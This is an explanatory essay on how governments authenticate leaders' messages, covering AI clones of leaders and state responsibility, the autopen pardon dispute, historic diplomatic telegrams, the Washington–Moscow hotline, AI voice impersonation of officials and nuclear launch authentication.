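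The argument that the clone's promise binds the state starts from the way judges infer intention from words and circumstances, because they cannot look into a minister's mind. In Ihlen's case, they gave little weight to what he would have said if he had known more. The president's office chose to give the clone the president's name and face and to let it discuss policy with diplomats, so it could hardly complain if one of them took an answer seriously. The International Law Commission also concedes that it is often hard to tell whether a state is bound by the intention it expressed or by the expectations it raised, and the Commission's principles give weight to how other states react. If the neighbour publicly welcomed the promise and the president's office then said nothing for a month, the neighbour would have a respectable case, though it would be relying on the silence at least as much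 as on the clone.

The argument against also relies on the circumstances. If the ambassador knows that a language model wrote the answer, he has no good reason to infer that the president decided anything about the reef. The power to commit a state belongs to people who hold certain offices or have the state's authorisation. A president who launches a clone has not obviously given it that power, and any doubt favours the narrow reading.

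Even a letter that a human official writes as part of his job can fail to bind the state. In a boundary dispute that an ICJ chamber decided in 1984, Canada relied on a letter from an official of the US Bureau of Land Management. The chamber held that Canada could not treat a letter on a technical matter as a declaration by the American government about its maritime boundaries.

The case against treating a clone's words as binding is much stronger than the case for it when the words are a single improvised reply, particularly if the clone begins by saying it is not the leader himself, as PMX AI did. The case against is weaker if the office secretly switches between the clone and the real president during a call. The rules on unilateral promises rest on good faith, so a state that deliberately created this confusion would be in a poor position to benefit from it.

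### Answering for words without being bound by them

International law has a separate, much stricter set of rules on when a state must answer for what its people do. The International Law Commission collected them in its 2001 Articles on state responsibility.

Under Article 4, the conduct of every state organ counts as the state's own, whether the organ is a president or a village policeman. Article 5 adds bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even when these people exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in their official capacity. The classic example is the Caire case of 1929. Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, and when he could not pay, they took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible, although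 no one had authorised this, because the officers had used their position and the army's premises.

Article 11 covers conduct that was not originally the state's but that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own. The ICJ could not establish that militants were acting for Iran when they seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. But it treated the occupation as Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and ordered it to continue.

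If the president's office runs a clone, the clone's output is most naturally the office's conduct, and the office can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the model didn't follow its instructions. If a contractor runs it, lawyers would ask what powers the law gave the contractor and how closely the government directed the work. If a political party runs it, the state probably isn't responsible for a reply unless it adopts that reply as its own.

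A clone's promise does not bind the state merely because unauthorised conduct counts as the state's own. Responsibility also requires the breach of an obligation, and telling an ambassador that dredging will stop breaches none. Whether the state must then stop dredging depends on the rules about promises, which require authority and intention. In its commentary on the 2001 Articles, the Commission warns readers to keep the two sets of rules apart.

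Suppose instead that a treaty obliges the government to keep a neighbour's weapons inspection reports secret, and the clone recites one to a journalist. The state has very likely broken the treaty, even though nobody decided to. It must stop the disclosures and repair the damage, but it gains no new duty to do what the clone said it would do.

A clone's threats raise a harder question than its promises, because the UN Charter forbids states to threaten force as well as to use it. A clone that threatened to shell a border town might therefore put its state in breach even though no official had made a decision. One could reply that a threat requires someone who intends to threaten. The 2001 Articles don't settle this, because under them whether intention matters depends on the particular obligation. A government might therefore be responsible for its clone's threats even though it isn't bound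 by its clone's promises.

### The president's signing machine

American lawyers have long argued about a simpler machine, the autopen, which reproduces a person's signature. In *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the president on law, concluded that the president can sign a bill by directing an aide to put his signature on it, for example by autopen. The opinion traces this back through centuries of English law, including a 1701 ruling that a man may tell someone else to write his name on a bill of exchange. But it adds that the president may not delegate "the decision to approve and sign a bill".

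In 2011, Barack Obama became the first president to sign legislation by autopen when he had an aide use one to sign an extension of the Patriot Act, according to Axios' *What to know about autopen, which Trump claims nullifies Biden pardons* (2025). This caused a minor controversy. The serious dispute began in March 2025, when Donald Trump claimed that Joe Biden's pardons were void because they were signed with an autopen.

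Biden's critics make two arguments, and the one about the autopen is weaker. The Daily Signal's *Biden Autopen Actions ‘Non-Delegable’ and ‘Invalid,’ Legal Analysis Finds* describes a memorandum in which the Oversight Project, a conservative group, argues that the 2005 opinion was wrong. But pardons may not need a signature at all, because a federal appeals panel found in 2024 that clemency does not have to be in writing, according to CBS News.

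The better argument is that aides made decisions that belonged to President Biden. The House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025) alleges that staff exercised presidential authority without his direct authorisation as his health declined. The committee's Republican majority declared his autopen actions void unless there was evidence that he had taken them himself. But Fortune (2025) reported that the Republicans gave no concrete example of a policy enacted without his knowledge.

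Biden's answer, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *DOJ officials say Biden autopen investigation has not closed despite reports* (2026), was "I made the decisions during my presidency." He told The New York Times in July 2025 that for the large batches of clemency, he had approved the standards for choosing prisoners, and staff then applied them to individual names. The Blaze's *Biden freed killers with a pen he didn't even hold*, a hostile opinion column, calls this delegation "flatly illegal". According to a White House memo quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Biden’s team wanted him to sign pardons by hand, not autopen*, Biden could take days or weeks to review a clemency package, which suggests real review, but in the latest round the vice president's approval had been enough to obtain his.

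Trump declared all the autopen documents "null, void, and of no further force or effect" in a December 2025 post, which The Daily Signal's *What's Next After Trump Voids Biden Autopen Orders?* reproduces. A president can revoke his predecessor's executive orders however they were signed, so only the clemency was at stake. Legal experts told PolitiFact that reversing a pardon would take a formal process, beginning with the government rearresting or prosecuting someone. The law professor Brian Kalt told PolitiFact that the Justice Department would then have to prove that Biden had not authorised the pardon.

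The department has mostly treated the grants as valid. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the department had decided it could not legally block Biden's sentence reductions, and prisons released nearly 2,000 people that summer. In March 2026 a source told CBS News (*Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*) that prosecutors had dropped their criminal inquiry because they could not find a "legal hook". But a senior official told the Washington Examiner that the inquiry was still open and that it concerned aides who might have bypassed Biden, since using an autopen was legal.

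*Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, August 2026) describes internal emails in which officials struggled to interpret and correct grants that had skipped the usual office. The emails are evidence of a disorderly process, but a president can still make a decision in a disorderly way. The Justice Department's *Office of Legal Counsel* page lists new opinions up to 5 November 2026, including none that withdraws the 2005 opinion.

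Trump has had the same trouble on a smaller scale. In November 2025 people noticed that several pardons posted online had identical copies of his signature, and officials replaced them, blaming a technical error. The legal historian Frank Bowman told Fortune (2025) that what matters is "whether the president intended to grant the pardon". A month later Bernadette Meyler pointed out in Stanford Law School's *DOJ claims it has the power to decide* (2025) that Trump was letting a Justice Department official decide who one of his pardons covered.

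A scripted avatar fits within the 2005 opinion because it delivers a decision that someone has already made. A conversational clone is harder to defend than what Biden's staff did. If a president approves a standard for reducing drug sentences, anyone can later check whether a prisoner on the list met it. An instruction to answer in the leader's voice and values can't be checked this way, because two opposite answers about a reef could both satisfy it.

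The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. The House committee would treat a signature as invalid until someone documents the decision behind it, while Kalt would accept it unless someone shows that no decision was made. Governments will have to make the same choice for AI stand-ins. The committee's rule would make an unauthorized reply harmless, but other countries couldn't be sure a genuine announcement was valid until the documentation arrived.

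### An official statement that was not an order

On 26 July 2017 Trump tweeted that the US government would "not accept or allow" transgender people to serve in the military in any capacity. His first tweet broke off mid-sentence after "allow", and the next came nine minutes later. BuzzFeed News reported that some people at the Pentagon feared in the meantime that he was about to announce military action, possibly against North Korea.

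Nobody doubted that the tweets were his, and as commander-in-chief he had authority over the armed forces. His press secretary had said the month before that the president's tweets were official statements. Yet the day after the tweets, General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the service chiefs that the policy would not change until the defence secretary had received the president's direction and issued guidance. The White House sent a formal memorandum on 25 August.

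Dunford treated the tweets as news of a decision and waited for the decision itself to arrive through the usual channel. He wasn't claiming that the tweets were forged or that the president lacked the power to make the decision. Launch orders have a separate channel. Waiting for formal orders would also protect an army from its leader's AI clone, since soldiers who don't act on the president's real tweets have no reason to act on a chatbot's imitation of them. A foreign government has less protection, because it may have to respond to what the president says before any memorandum exists.

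### The airline that answered for its chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduction within 90 days, and he kept a screenshot. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, explained on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel.

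In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

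That part of the reasoning would apply well to states. A government that blamed its clone as if it were someone else would face much the same obstacle in Articles 4 and 7.

The rest of the Air Canada ruling applies poorly to states. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation rather than holding it to a promise. Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care to be accurate, failed to take it, and caused a loss when he reasonably relied on the answer. States owe each other no such general duty. The ruling also didn't depend on Air Canada's intentions, whereas a state's intention to be bound is central to a unilateral promise.

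Reasonable reliance would also be judged differently in diplomacy. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. An ambassador can call the foreign ministry to check, and is expected to be suspicious as part of the job. The decision does not bind other courts even in British Columbia, and a state usually cannot be sued before an international court without its consent.

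An ambassador who gets a welcome promise from a clone can ask the foreign ministry to confirm it. Denmark sought similar confirmation in January 1921, when it asked Norway to put Ihlen's assurance in writing, but Norway refused. Denmark still won its case, because Ihlen had the power to make the promise and both countries knew he had made it. If a ministry refused to confirm its clone's promise, the ambassador would probably have no promise to enforce.

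## Diplomatic messages from sealed letters to the Washington–Moscow hotline

Long before the telephone, diplomats had to decide whether to believe messages from distant rulers. They developed several tools for this, each useful for answering only one or two of the five questions about a message.

A wax seal pressed with the ruler's own stamp was evidence that a letter came from the ruler, and an unbroken seal was also evidence that the letter had not been altered. Seals were weaker evidence than they looked, because they could be forged. In the eighteenth century, a secret office in Vienna melted the seals on foreign embassies' letters, copied the contents, resealed the letters with forgeries and returned them to the post the same morning.

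A letter of credence establishes an ambassador's authority. One head of state signs it to ask another to believe what the ambassador says on the government's behalf, and new ambassadors still present one. The letter vouches for the person and not for any particular message, so it also covers the ambassador's mistakes. If an ambassador garbles a message, though, the government can at least ask him what he was told to say.

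Governments used ciphers mainly for secrecy, but ciphers also gave some evidence of who sent a message. If a telegram decoded into sensible German with a secret German codebook, the sender probably had the book, but could have stolen it.

The most thorough method was for an envoy to hand a note to the foreign minister in person. The minister recognized the envoy, could ask him whether the note replaced the previous day's, and could watch him answer. Both men then reported the meeting, which is how Ihlen's promise about Greenland was recorded in the files of two governments.

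### The telegram Bismarck shortened

In July 1870 Leopold of Hohenzollern, a relative of the Prussian king, gave up his candidacy for the Spanish throne after French protests. The French ambassador, Vincent Benedetti, then approached King Wilhelm in the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise never to support such a candidacy again. Wilhelm refused. Later that day Leopold confirmed his withdrawal to Wilhelm, who sent an adjutant to tell Benedetti this and that the king had nothing further to say.

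An official travelling with the king telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's minister-president, with the king's permission to publish the news. Bismarck cut it roughly in half and released it that evening. His version left out the prince's confirmation, so the king seemed to have turned the ambassador away merely for asking. The French translation made this worse by turning the German *Adjutant*, a senior aide, into *adjudant*, a rank not far above sergeant. France declared war on 19 July.

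The published Ems telegram did come from the Prussian government, and the king had agreed to its publication. Only its integrity was poor, because Bismarck had shortened the text, and readers couldn't see that without the original. A seal wouldn't have helped, since Bismarck would have sealed his own version.

The French ministers could check the telegram against the report from Benedetti, who had been at Ems. He later maintained that nobody there had insulted anyone. The ministers went to war anyway. They had other reasons to fight, so the telegram probably deserves less blame for the war than it usually gets.

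### How Washington checked the Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used a secret telegram to offer Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the First World War. Germany would help Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers intercepted the telegram and gave it to the Americans, and newspapers printed it on 1 March.

Britain badly wanted the United States in the war, so many Americans suspected that the telegram was a British forgery. Bellamy's *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2016) recounts that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge questioned the text and Senator Benjamin Tillman called it a fraud. Zimmermann had also hoped to recruit Japan, and Tillman objected that Japan hated Germany "more than the devil is said to hate holy water".

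The American government could check the message against Western Union's coded copy. *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in a journal of the US National Security Agency, explains that the company had this copy because the German embassy in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico by commercial telegraph. The government retrieved the copy and sent it to London, where Edward Bell, an official at the American embassy, decoded it with keys from the British codebreakers. His worksheet, reproduced in DocsTeach's *Decode Worksheet for the Zimmermann Telegram* (1917), is dated 2 March.

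Western Union's copy was strong evidence that the German embassy had sent those numbers to Mexico, because the British did not keep the company's files. Bell's decoding was slightly weaker evidence of what the numbers meant, because the British, who were under suspicion, had supplied the keys. They could have invented meanings for the code groups in one telegram, but those meanings would have turned any other German telegram in the same code into nonsense, so an American with access to Western Union's files could have caught the deception.

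This satisfied the government, but the government could not show sceptical senators how it had obtained the text without exposing the British codebreakers. Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, guaranteed that the telegram was genuine and said that explaining more would endanger lives. Zimmermann settled the argument on 3 March by admitting that he had written it. Historians still find his admission hard to explain, because many people would have readily believed a denial.

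The German inquiry into the leak went wrong because it relied on the telegram's date. The published text carried the date on which the embassy in Washington had forwarded it, not the earlier date from Berlin. The British had bribed a telegraph employee in Mexico City for the forwarded copy so that the leak would appear to have happened in the Americas. The investigators concluded that a traitor was to blame and that nobody had broken their codes. They also noted that the embassy in Washington had not changed the combination on its code cabinet since 1902.

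### Why the hotline carried text

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took about 12 hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret a 3,000-word settlement offer from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. A harsher message arrived the next morning. Some of President Kennedy's advisers thought Khrushchev had written the first message himself and that his colleagues were behind the second.

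The two governments addressed the delay in a *Memorandum of Understanding*, which they signed in Geneva on 20 June 1963. It provided for a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio link through Tangier as the backup. Each government also promised "prompt delivery to its head of government" of messages from the other leader. The link opened on 30 August, with teleprinters at each end rather than the red telephone shown in films.

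Crypto Museum gives two reasons why the hotline used text instead of speech. In the 1960s it was very hard to encrypt speech reliably without revealing secret technology to the other side. More importantly, leaders speaking different languages could easily misunderstand each other, while a written message gave translators time. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so the receiving government could always check the original wording.

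The historian Bernd Greiner says in DW's *Ukraine war* that a telex, unlike a telephone, couldn't be tapped. In fact, anyone with access to the cable could have tapped it, but the encryption made doing so useless.

A drawback of choosing text was that a teleprinter offers no equivalent to a familiar voice, which in 1963 was good evidence of who was speaking. That drawback is much smaller now that voices can be cloned.

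### One-time tape and endless test messages

The encryption machines came from Norway, which both sides could accept, and they used *one-time tape*, a roll of paper punched with random characters. Suppose an operator in Washington sends the letter T:

1. The teleprinter turns T into five on-or-off pulses, 00001.
2. The tape supplies five random pulses, say 10101.
3. The machine compares the two sets position by position and sends 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The result is 10100, which happens to be the letter S.
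4. The machine in Moscow has an identical tape at the same position. It compares 10100 with 10101 in the same way and gets 00001, so it prints T.
5. The operators never use that stretch of tape again.

An eavesdropper who intercepts the encrypted letter S can't tell which letter was sent, because any letter could have become S with the right random character on the tape. If the tape is truly random and stays secret, no computer can break the code.

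Each government made the tapes for the messages it would send, and its embassy in the other capital delivered copies to the terminal there. The new hotline therefore still depended on accredited diplomats to carry packages.

The tapes were also evidence of who had sent a message. If it decoded into sensible Russian, the sender had a tape that only the Soviet government and the American terminal were supposed to hold. This would convince the operators in Washington that the message came from Moscow, but it would not convince an outside party such as the United Nations. As with a WhatsApp chat, both ends held the same key, so the Americans could have made up the message themselves.

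The integrity of the messages was less secure. Someone who controlled the cable and correctly guessed that a message contained the words WILL NOT ATTACK, and where, could have altered it without the key tape. Flipping the first two pulses of the encrypted T would change, for example, 10100 to 01100. Moscow's machine would decode that as 11001, the code for W, and print WILL NOW ATTACK. Nobody is known to have tried this, and guessing the exact words and their position would have been very hard, but a digital signature would have exposed the change.

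Operators tested the link around the clock, with Washington sending in even hours and Moscow in odd ones. The first American message was "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back", followed by the ten digits, which together use every letter and number key. The Soviet operators replied with a poetic description of the Moscow sunset. Later tests included passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and Chekhov.

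The hotline tests revealed broken cables, such as the one that a Finnish farmer ploughed up. They also confirmed that the tapes at the two ends were still synchronized. Without the tests, silence during a crisis might have meant either a fault or a refusal to answer. The constant test traffic also helped hide real messages from anyone monitoring the line.

The American operators chose their test passages carefully. They avoided *Winnie-the-Pooh*, for example, because the bear is a symbol of Russia.

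### "Is the president at the machine?"

The first substantive hotline message arrived at 7:59 on the morning of 5 June 1967, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. War had broken out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wanted both powers to help end it. He also asked whether President Lyndon Johnson was standing at the machine. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Russians asked this more than once before they would begin.

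The Soviets had good reason to ask whether the president was present, but the hotline gave them no way to verify the answer. The teleprinter was in the Pentagon, and technicians had to improvise a connection to the White House. The Americans could only type that the president was there, and an operator could have typed the same thing in his absence.

Operators seem to have affected the wording of at least one message. Thompson recalled that Johnson's first reply addressed the premier as "Comrade Kosygin" because the American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts for the proper form of address. The Soviet side wondered whether Johnson was mocking them. But the archived copies of *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) are addressed to "Chairman Kosygin". If Thompson remembered correctly, someone changed the greeting after Johnson approved the text at 8:47 and before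 Moscow received it at 8:59. Moscow therefore probably received a message from the right terminal that included a word the president hadn't chosen.

A fast link also didn't prevent the Soviet government from taking two conflicting positions, both authentic. On 6 June Johnson proposed a ceasefire with a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply, and in the meantime his representative at the United Nations agreed to a ceasefire without withdrawal. Kosygin then wanted to get out of that agreement. The Americans would probably have accepted a withdrawal, but they held him to what his representative had agreed.

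Thompson thought the best use of the hotline came on 8 June, after an attack on the American ship *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to the scene, so that Moscow wouldn't misread their movement as an intervention.

Two days later Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would act, "including military" action, unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* describes how Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure it included the word "military". Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, tried to find out from friendly embassies in Damascus whether Israel was advancing as Kosygin claimed.

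Johnson answered calmly in writing and had the Sixth Fleet turn towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines following the fleet would report the turn to Moscow immediately. The Soviet leadership would therefore also learn of Johnson's resolve from its own sailors, whose reports could not be controlled by someone forging teleprinter messages.

### From teleprinters to e-mail

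In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits and more terminals. The annex to their agreement allowed only one terminal in each country to be connected at a time, which made it less likely that two offices would send conflicting messages. Under a 1984 agreement, they added fax machines, which could send maps and handwriting. The encryption worked on the same principle as before, but its random characters now came on floppy disks. Since 2008, official messages have travelled as e-mail over a dedicated computer network, and the operators have used a chat function to coordinate.

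The presidents also have a separate link for voice and video, which people often call the hotline too. This may explain some contradictory Russian statements. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the old channel was no longer active and that a protected line for the two presidents had replaced it. After Joe Biden left office, another TASS report quoted Peskov as saying that the hotline remained in place. *Ryabkov Announces Preservation of Elements of Strategic Stability with the US* (Kunitsyna, 2026) reports that Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said in June 2026 that the hotlines between the two countries were still working.

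France and Britain set up their own hotlines to Moscow in the 1960s, and China did so in 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. In November 2026, the American envoy Jared Kushner called for emergency lines between Russia, NATO and Europe.

A government receiving a message on such a link can be fairly sure it came from the other government's terminal, but can't tell who composed it or whether the leader read it. Kennedy's advisers would have had the same doubts about Khrushchev's second letter even if it had arrived within a minute. If a president let a language model draft his replies and stopped reading them, the link would give the other government the same assurance about them as about the message Johnson approved in 1967. The two governments would have to agree separately on who must approve a message before an operator sends it.

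### The emir's speech that nobody heard

Early on 24 May 2017, Qatar's state news agency published a story saying that the country's emir, Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, had praised Iran and Hamas at a military ceremony. Qatar soon said that hackers had planted the story and that the emir had attended the ceremony but given no speech. Saudi and Emirati television went on reporting the remarks as genuine. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and closed their borders and airspace to it. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

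Anyone who checked the news agency's official website would have found the remarks there. Its Twitter account offered no independent confirmation, because the hackers had taken that over too. There was no check outside the agency, such as a call to the emir's office or to one of the many people at the ceremony.

That explains how reporters and the public could be misled, but it hardly explains the blockade. The four governments had embassies in Doha and nearly two weeks to ask, and they did not accept Qatar's denial. Their later demands concerned long-standing quarrels, including those over Qatar's television network, Al Jazeera, and its ties with Iran. In July 2017 The Washington Post reported that, according to American intelligence officials, senior Emirati officials had discussed the hack the day before it happened. The Emirates denied involvement. The false speech may have given the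 four governments an occasion to do what they already wanted, much as the Ems telegram did for France and Prussia.

### Rubio's voice on Signal

In the summer of 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted at least five officials through the messaging service Signal, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. Mishcon de Reya's *AI impersonation of US senator sparks national security concerns* (2025) describes the cable of 3 July in which the State Department warned its embassies. Investigators thought the impostor wanted access to official accounts rather than money. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed.

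The exchange lacked a check on the sender's identity at first contact. Signal encrypts messages well and can show that today's message comes from the same account as yesterday's, but it doesn't establish that the account belongs to Rubio. The impostor used an official-looking State Department address, which press reports described as only the account's display name, something anyone can type. The hotline avoided this problem because an embassy delivered the tapes in advance, whereas the ministers had only a name on a screen and a voice.

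In March 2025, senior American officials discussed military strikes in a Signal group that accidentally included a journalist. A foreign minister who remembered this might reasonably have believed that Rubio used Signal for official business.

All three ministers had an easy second-channel check, which was to stop the conversation and call the American embassy on a number their staff already had. The number must not come from the suspicious message, or the same forger may answer. The delay might irritate a real secretary of state, but his own department has good reason to prefer it.

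### A recommended caller from Kyiv

Theodoros Rousopoulos, president of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), spoke on Zoom with a supposed senior official from the Ukrainian president's administration about the assembly's plans for a dialogue with Russian democratic forces. In a statement published by PACE, he said he had agreed to the call because a high-ranking member of one of its political groups recommended it. The same colleague later told him that the caller was an impostor who had used AI. Rousopoulos said he had shared nothing sensitive.

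The recommendation worked rather like a letter of credence, except that it came from a colleague instead of from Ukraine. Rousopoulos evidently trusted his colleague, who had himself been deceived, and neither had confirmed the caller's identity with Kyiv. Ukraine has a diplomatic mission in Strasbourg, where the assembly sits, whose staff could have confirmed whether the official had asked for a call.

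Rousopoulos also worried that someone might alter the content of the call and use it to smear him. The impostor may well have a recording, and unless Rousopoulos has one too, he would struggle to prove what an edited version left out. By describing the call publicly, he at least put his own account on record before any clip appeared.

His statement doesn't explain how anyone established that the caller used AI. In 2021 several European parliamentarians believed that they had spoken to a deepfake of an aide to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but two Russian pranksters said that they had used only make-up and a flattering camera angle. A call to the Ukrainian mission would have exposed the impostor whether he used AI or make-up.

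## How nuclear forces authenticate an order

Nothing required Rousopoulos to check with the Ukrainian mission before he took the impostor's call. A nuclear launch crew, by contrast, must compare every order with codes it already holds. If they don't match, the crew doesn't carry out the order, however much it sounds like the president.

Governments keep most of their procedures for authenticating nuclear orders secret. The American procedure is the best documented, because officials publish handbooks, testify to Congress and talk after they retire. Knight-Boyle (2025) reconstructed the procedure from such sources in *All the King's Weapons*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington.

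### From the president's card to the launch keys

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the law doesn't require him to ask anyone first. An order would travel as follows:

1. The president speaks to the military command centre in the Pentagon over secure equipment. An officer carries this near him at all times in a briefcase called the football.
2. He proves his identity with a code on a plastic card, known as the biscuit. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, described a short exchange in which the command centre reads out a challenge of two letters and the president reads the matching reply from his card.
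3. The command centre turns his choice into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of reportedly about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons.
4. Each crew takes a sealed card from a locked safe and compares its codes with those in the message.
5. If they match, the two officers in a missile bunker enter the plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the same moment. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people.

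The command centre could send the message within a minute of hearing the president's choice. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the crews received it, and nobody can recall the missiles once they launch.

The code on the president's card, often called "the nuclear codes", only identifies him. A machine at the National Security Agency produces a new code every day, so a forger with a perfect clone of the president's voice and a recording of last week's exchange would still give the wrong reply.

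Bill Clinton reportedly lost his code card for months. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI recovered it from a bin. Someone who found the card could not have started a war with it alone. They would also have needed the secure equipment and a way to convince senior officers that they were the president. Voice cloning has made that impersonation easier than it was in 1981.

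The sealed cards protect the other end of the chain. Suppose the code were six random letters. Someone who broadcast a correctly formatted message without having seen the card would have one chance in about 309 million of guessing the code. As with the hotline's paper tapes, both ends hold the same secret, so a matching code convinces the crew but would prove little to outsiders.

The two officers in a bunker have to agree that the codes match, whether or not they agree with the order. In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), a former trainee, Harold Hering, recalls that each officer decoded the message separately and that both carried pistols in case one tried to force the other. Five crews of two control each squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch all of them. A single rogue crew therefore can't start a war, but if three crews refused a genuine order, the other two could still launch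 every missile.

### An authentic order and an unlocked weapon

A crew uses an authentication code to determine whether it should carry out an order, and a release code to make carrying it out physically possible. The two are easy to confuse because they now travel in the same message, but for decades some weapons had authentication codes and no release codes.

John F. Kennedy worried about American nuclear weapons at foreign bases, where a couple of American guards held the keys. He ordered that every weapon kept overseas have a lock. The earliest were combination locks, the historian Alex Wellerstein told Radiolab. A guard who gave in to a threat could then hand over the weapon but couldn't unlock it.

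American submarines had no comparable lock until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded controls to their missiles. Until then, a crew that had lost contact with its commanders could physically have launched its missiles on its own, without an authentic order. British submarines still have no such lock, and the Royal Navy relies on the discipline of their crews.

A lock also protects a weapon only if its code stays secret. Blair claimed that the Air Force had for years set the unlock code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, so that nobody would waste time on it in a war. The Air Force denied this. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that Blair also worked out how to launch the missiles in his charge without authorisation, but it gives their number as both 200 and 150.

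### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering, a former rescue helicopter pilot in Vietnam, began training as a missile launch officer in California in 1973. He was satisfied with the checks on the crews. But when an instructor mentioned that the United States might strike first, he noticed that nobody had described any check on the president, and he asked about this at the end of the class.

The usual version of his question, repeated in Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, is how he could know that an order "came from a sane president". But in the letter he then wrote at the instructor's request, and read aloud to Radiolab four decades later, he worried about "an invalid, unlawful order". These worries differ because a sane president can give an unlawful order, and an unstable one can give a lawful order for bad reasons. A code on a card would not show whether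 the president was sane or the order lawful.

Hering said he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience". The Air Force pulled him out of training about six days before graduation, told him he had no need to know, and eventually discharged him, after which he drove trucks. He told an interviewer, "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being."

The Air Force treated him badly, but it had good reason not to let crews question orders. If crews had to satisfy themselves that an order was wise, each crew would in effect debate national policy for itself, and an enemy might doubt that the United States would ever retaliate. Crews also can't judge an order well because, as Knight-Boyle points out, officers underground have almost no information about why it was issued or whether an attack is under way. They have to presume that the order is lawful.

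The order therefore has to be judged before the message leaves the command centre. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected order should ask the president to explain it, and that they must refuse an illegal one. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. This is a reasonable safeguard when no attack appears to be under way. If missiles appear to be on their way, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide, which leaves little time for anyone to assess his state of mind.

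Officials have occasionally improvised a further check. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about Richard Nixon that he told officers to bring any launch order to him or to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. An officer who received a launch order would then have had to choose between two authentic instructions, one from the president and one from a defence secretary who had no legal power to block a launch.

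### What a public post can still do

A public statement cannot pass as an order because it gives crews nothing to compare with their sealed cards. Reagan's joke that bombing would begin in five minutes could not have started a strike, and neither could a deepfake of a president ordering one or a real post on his own account.

The people who decide whether to send an order have no such protection, because they also get information from the news. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that adversaries could forge audio or video of leaders during a crisis to distort decision-makers' judgement. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, doubts that automated launching is the most likely danger and worries more about information that reaches decision-makers from outside the guarded system.

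American forces check warnings of an attack with two kinds of sensors. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars track missiles in flight. The two rely on different physics, so one fault is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. A forged declaration of war produces neither heat nor a radar echo, which is the best reason to think a fake video alone won't cause a nuclear war.

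A convincing clip of the other side's leader could still change how officials read an ambiguous warning. Suppose they put the chance of an attack on a given night at 1 in 1,000. Satellites then detect a signal that is 100 times likelier if there is an attack than if there isn't. The chance rises to about 9 percent, and sensible advisers would wait for more evidence. If the clip had first persuaded them that the chance was 1 in 20, the same signal would raise it to 84 percent. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any ambiguous warning. Radar might not confirm anything until about ten minutes after a launch, and a president could decide before then.

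In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that said "This is not a drill." The warning was false, even though it came from the right agency over the right system. A text message correcting it went out 38 minutes later. The armed forces knew from their own sensors that no missile was coming, but residents had only their phones to go on. Knight-Boyle asks how officials would have interpreted such an alert during a confrontation with a nuclear power, when a cyberattack might have seemed as likely as a mistake.

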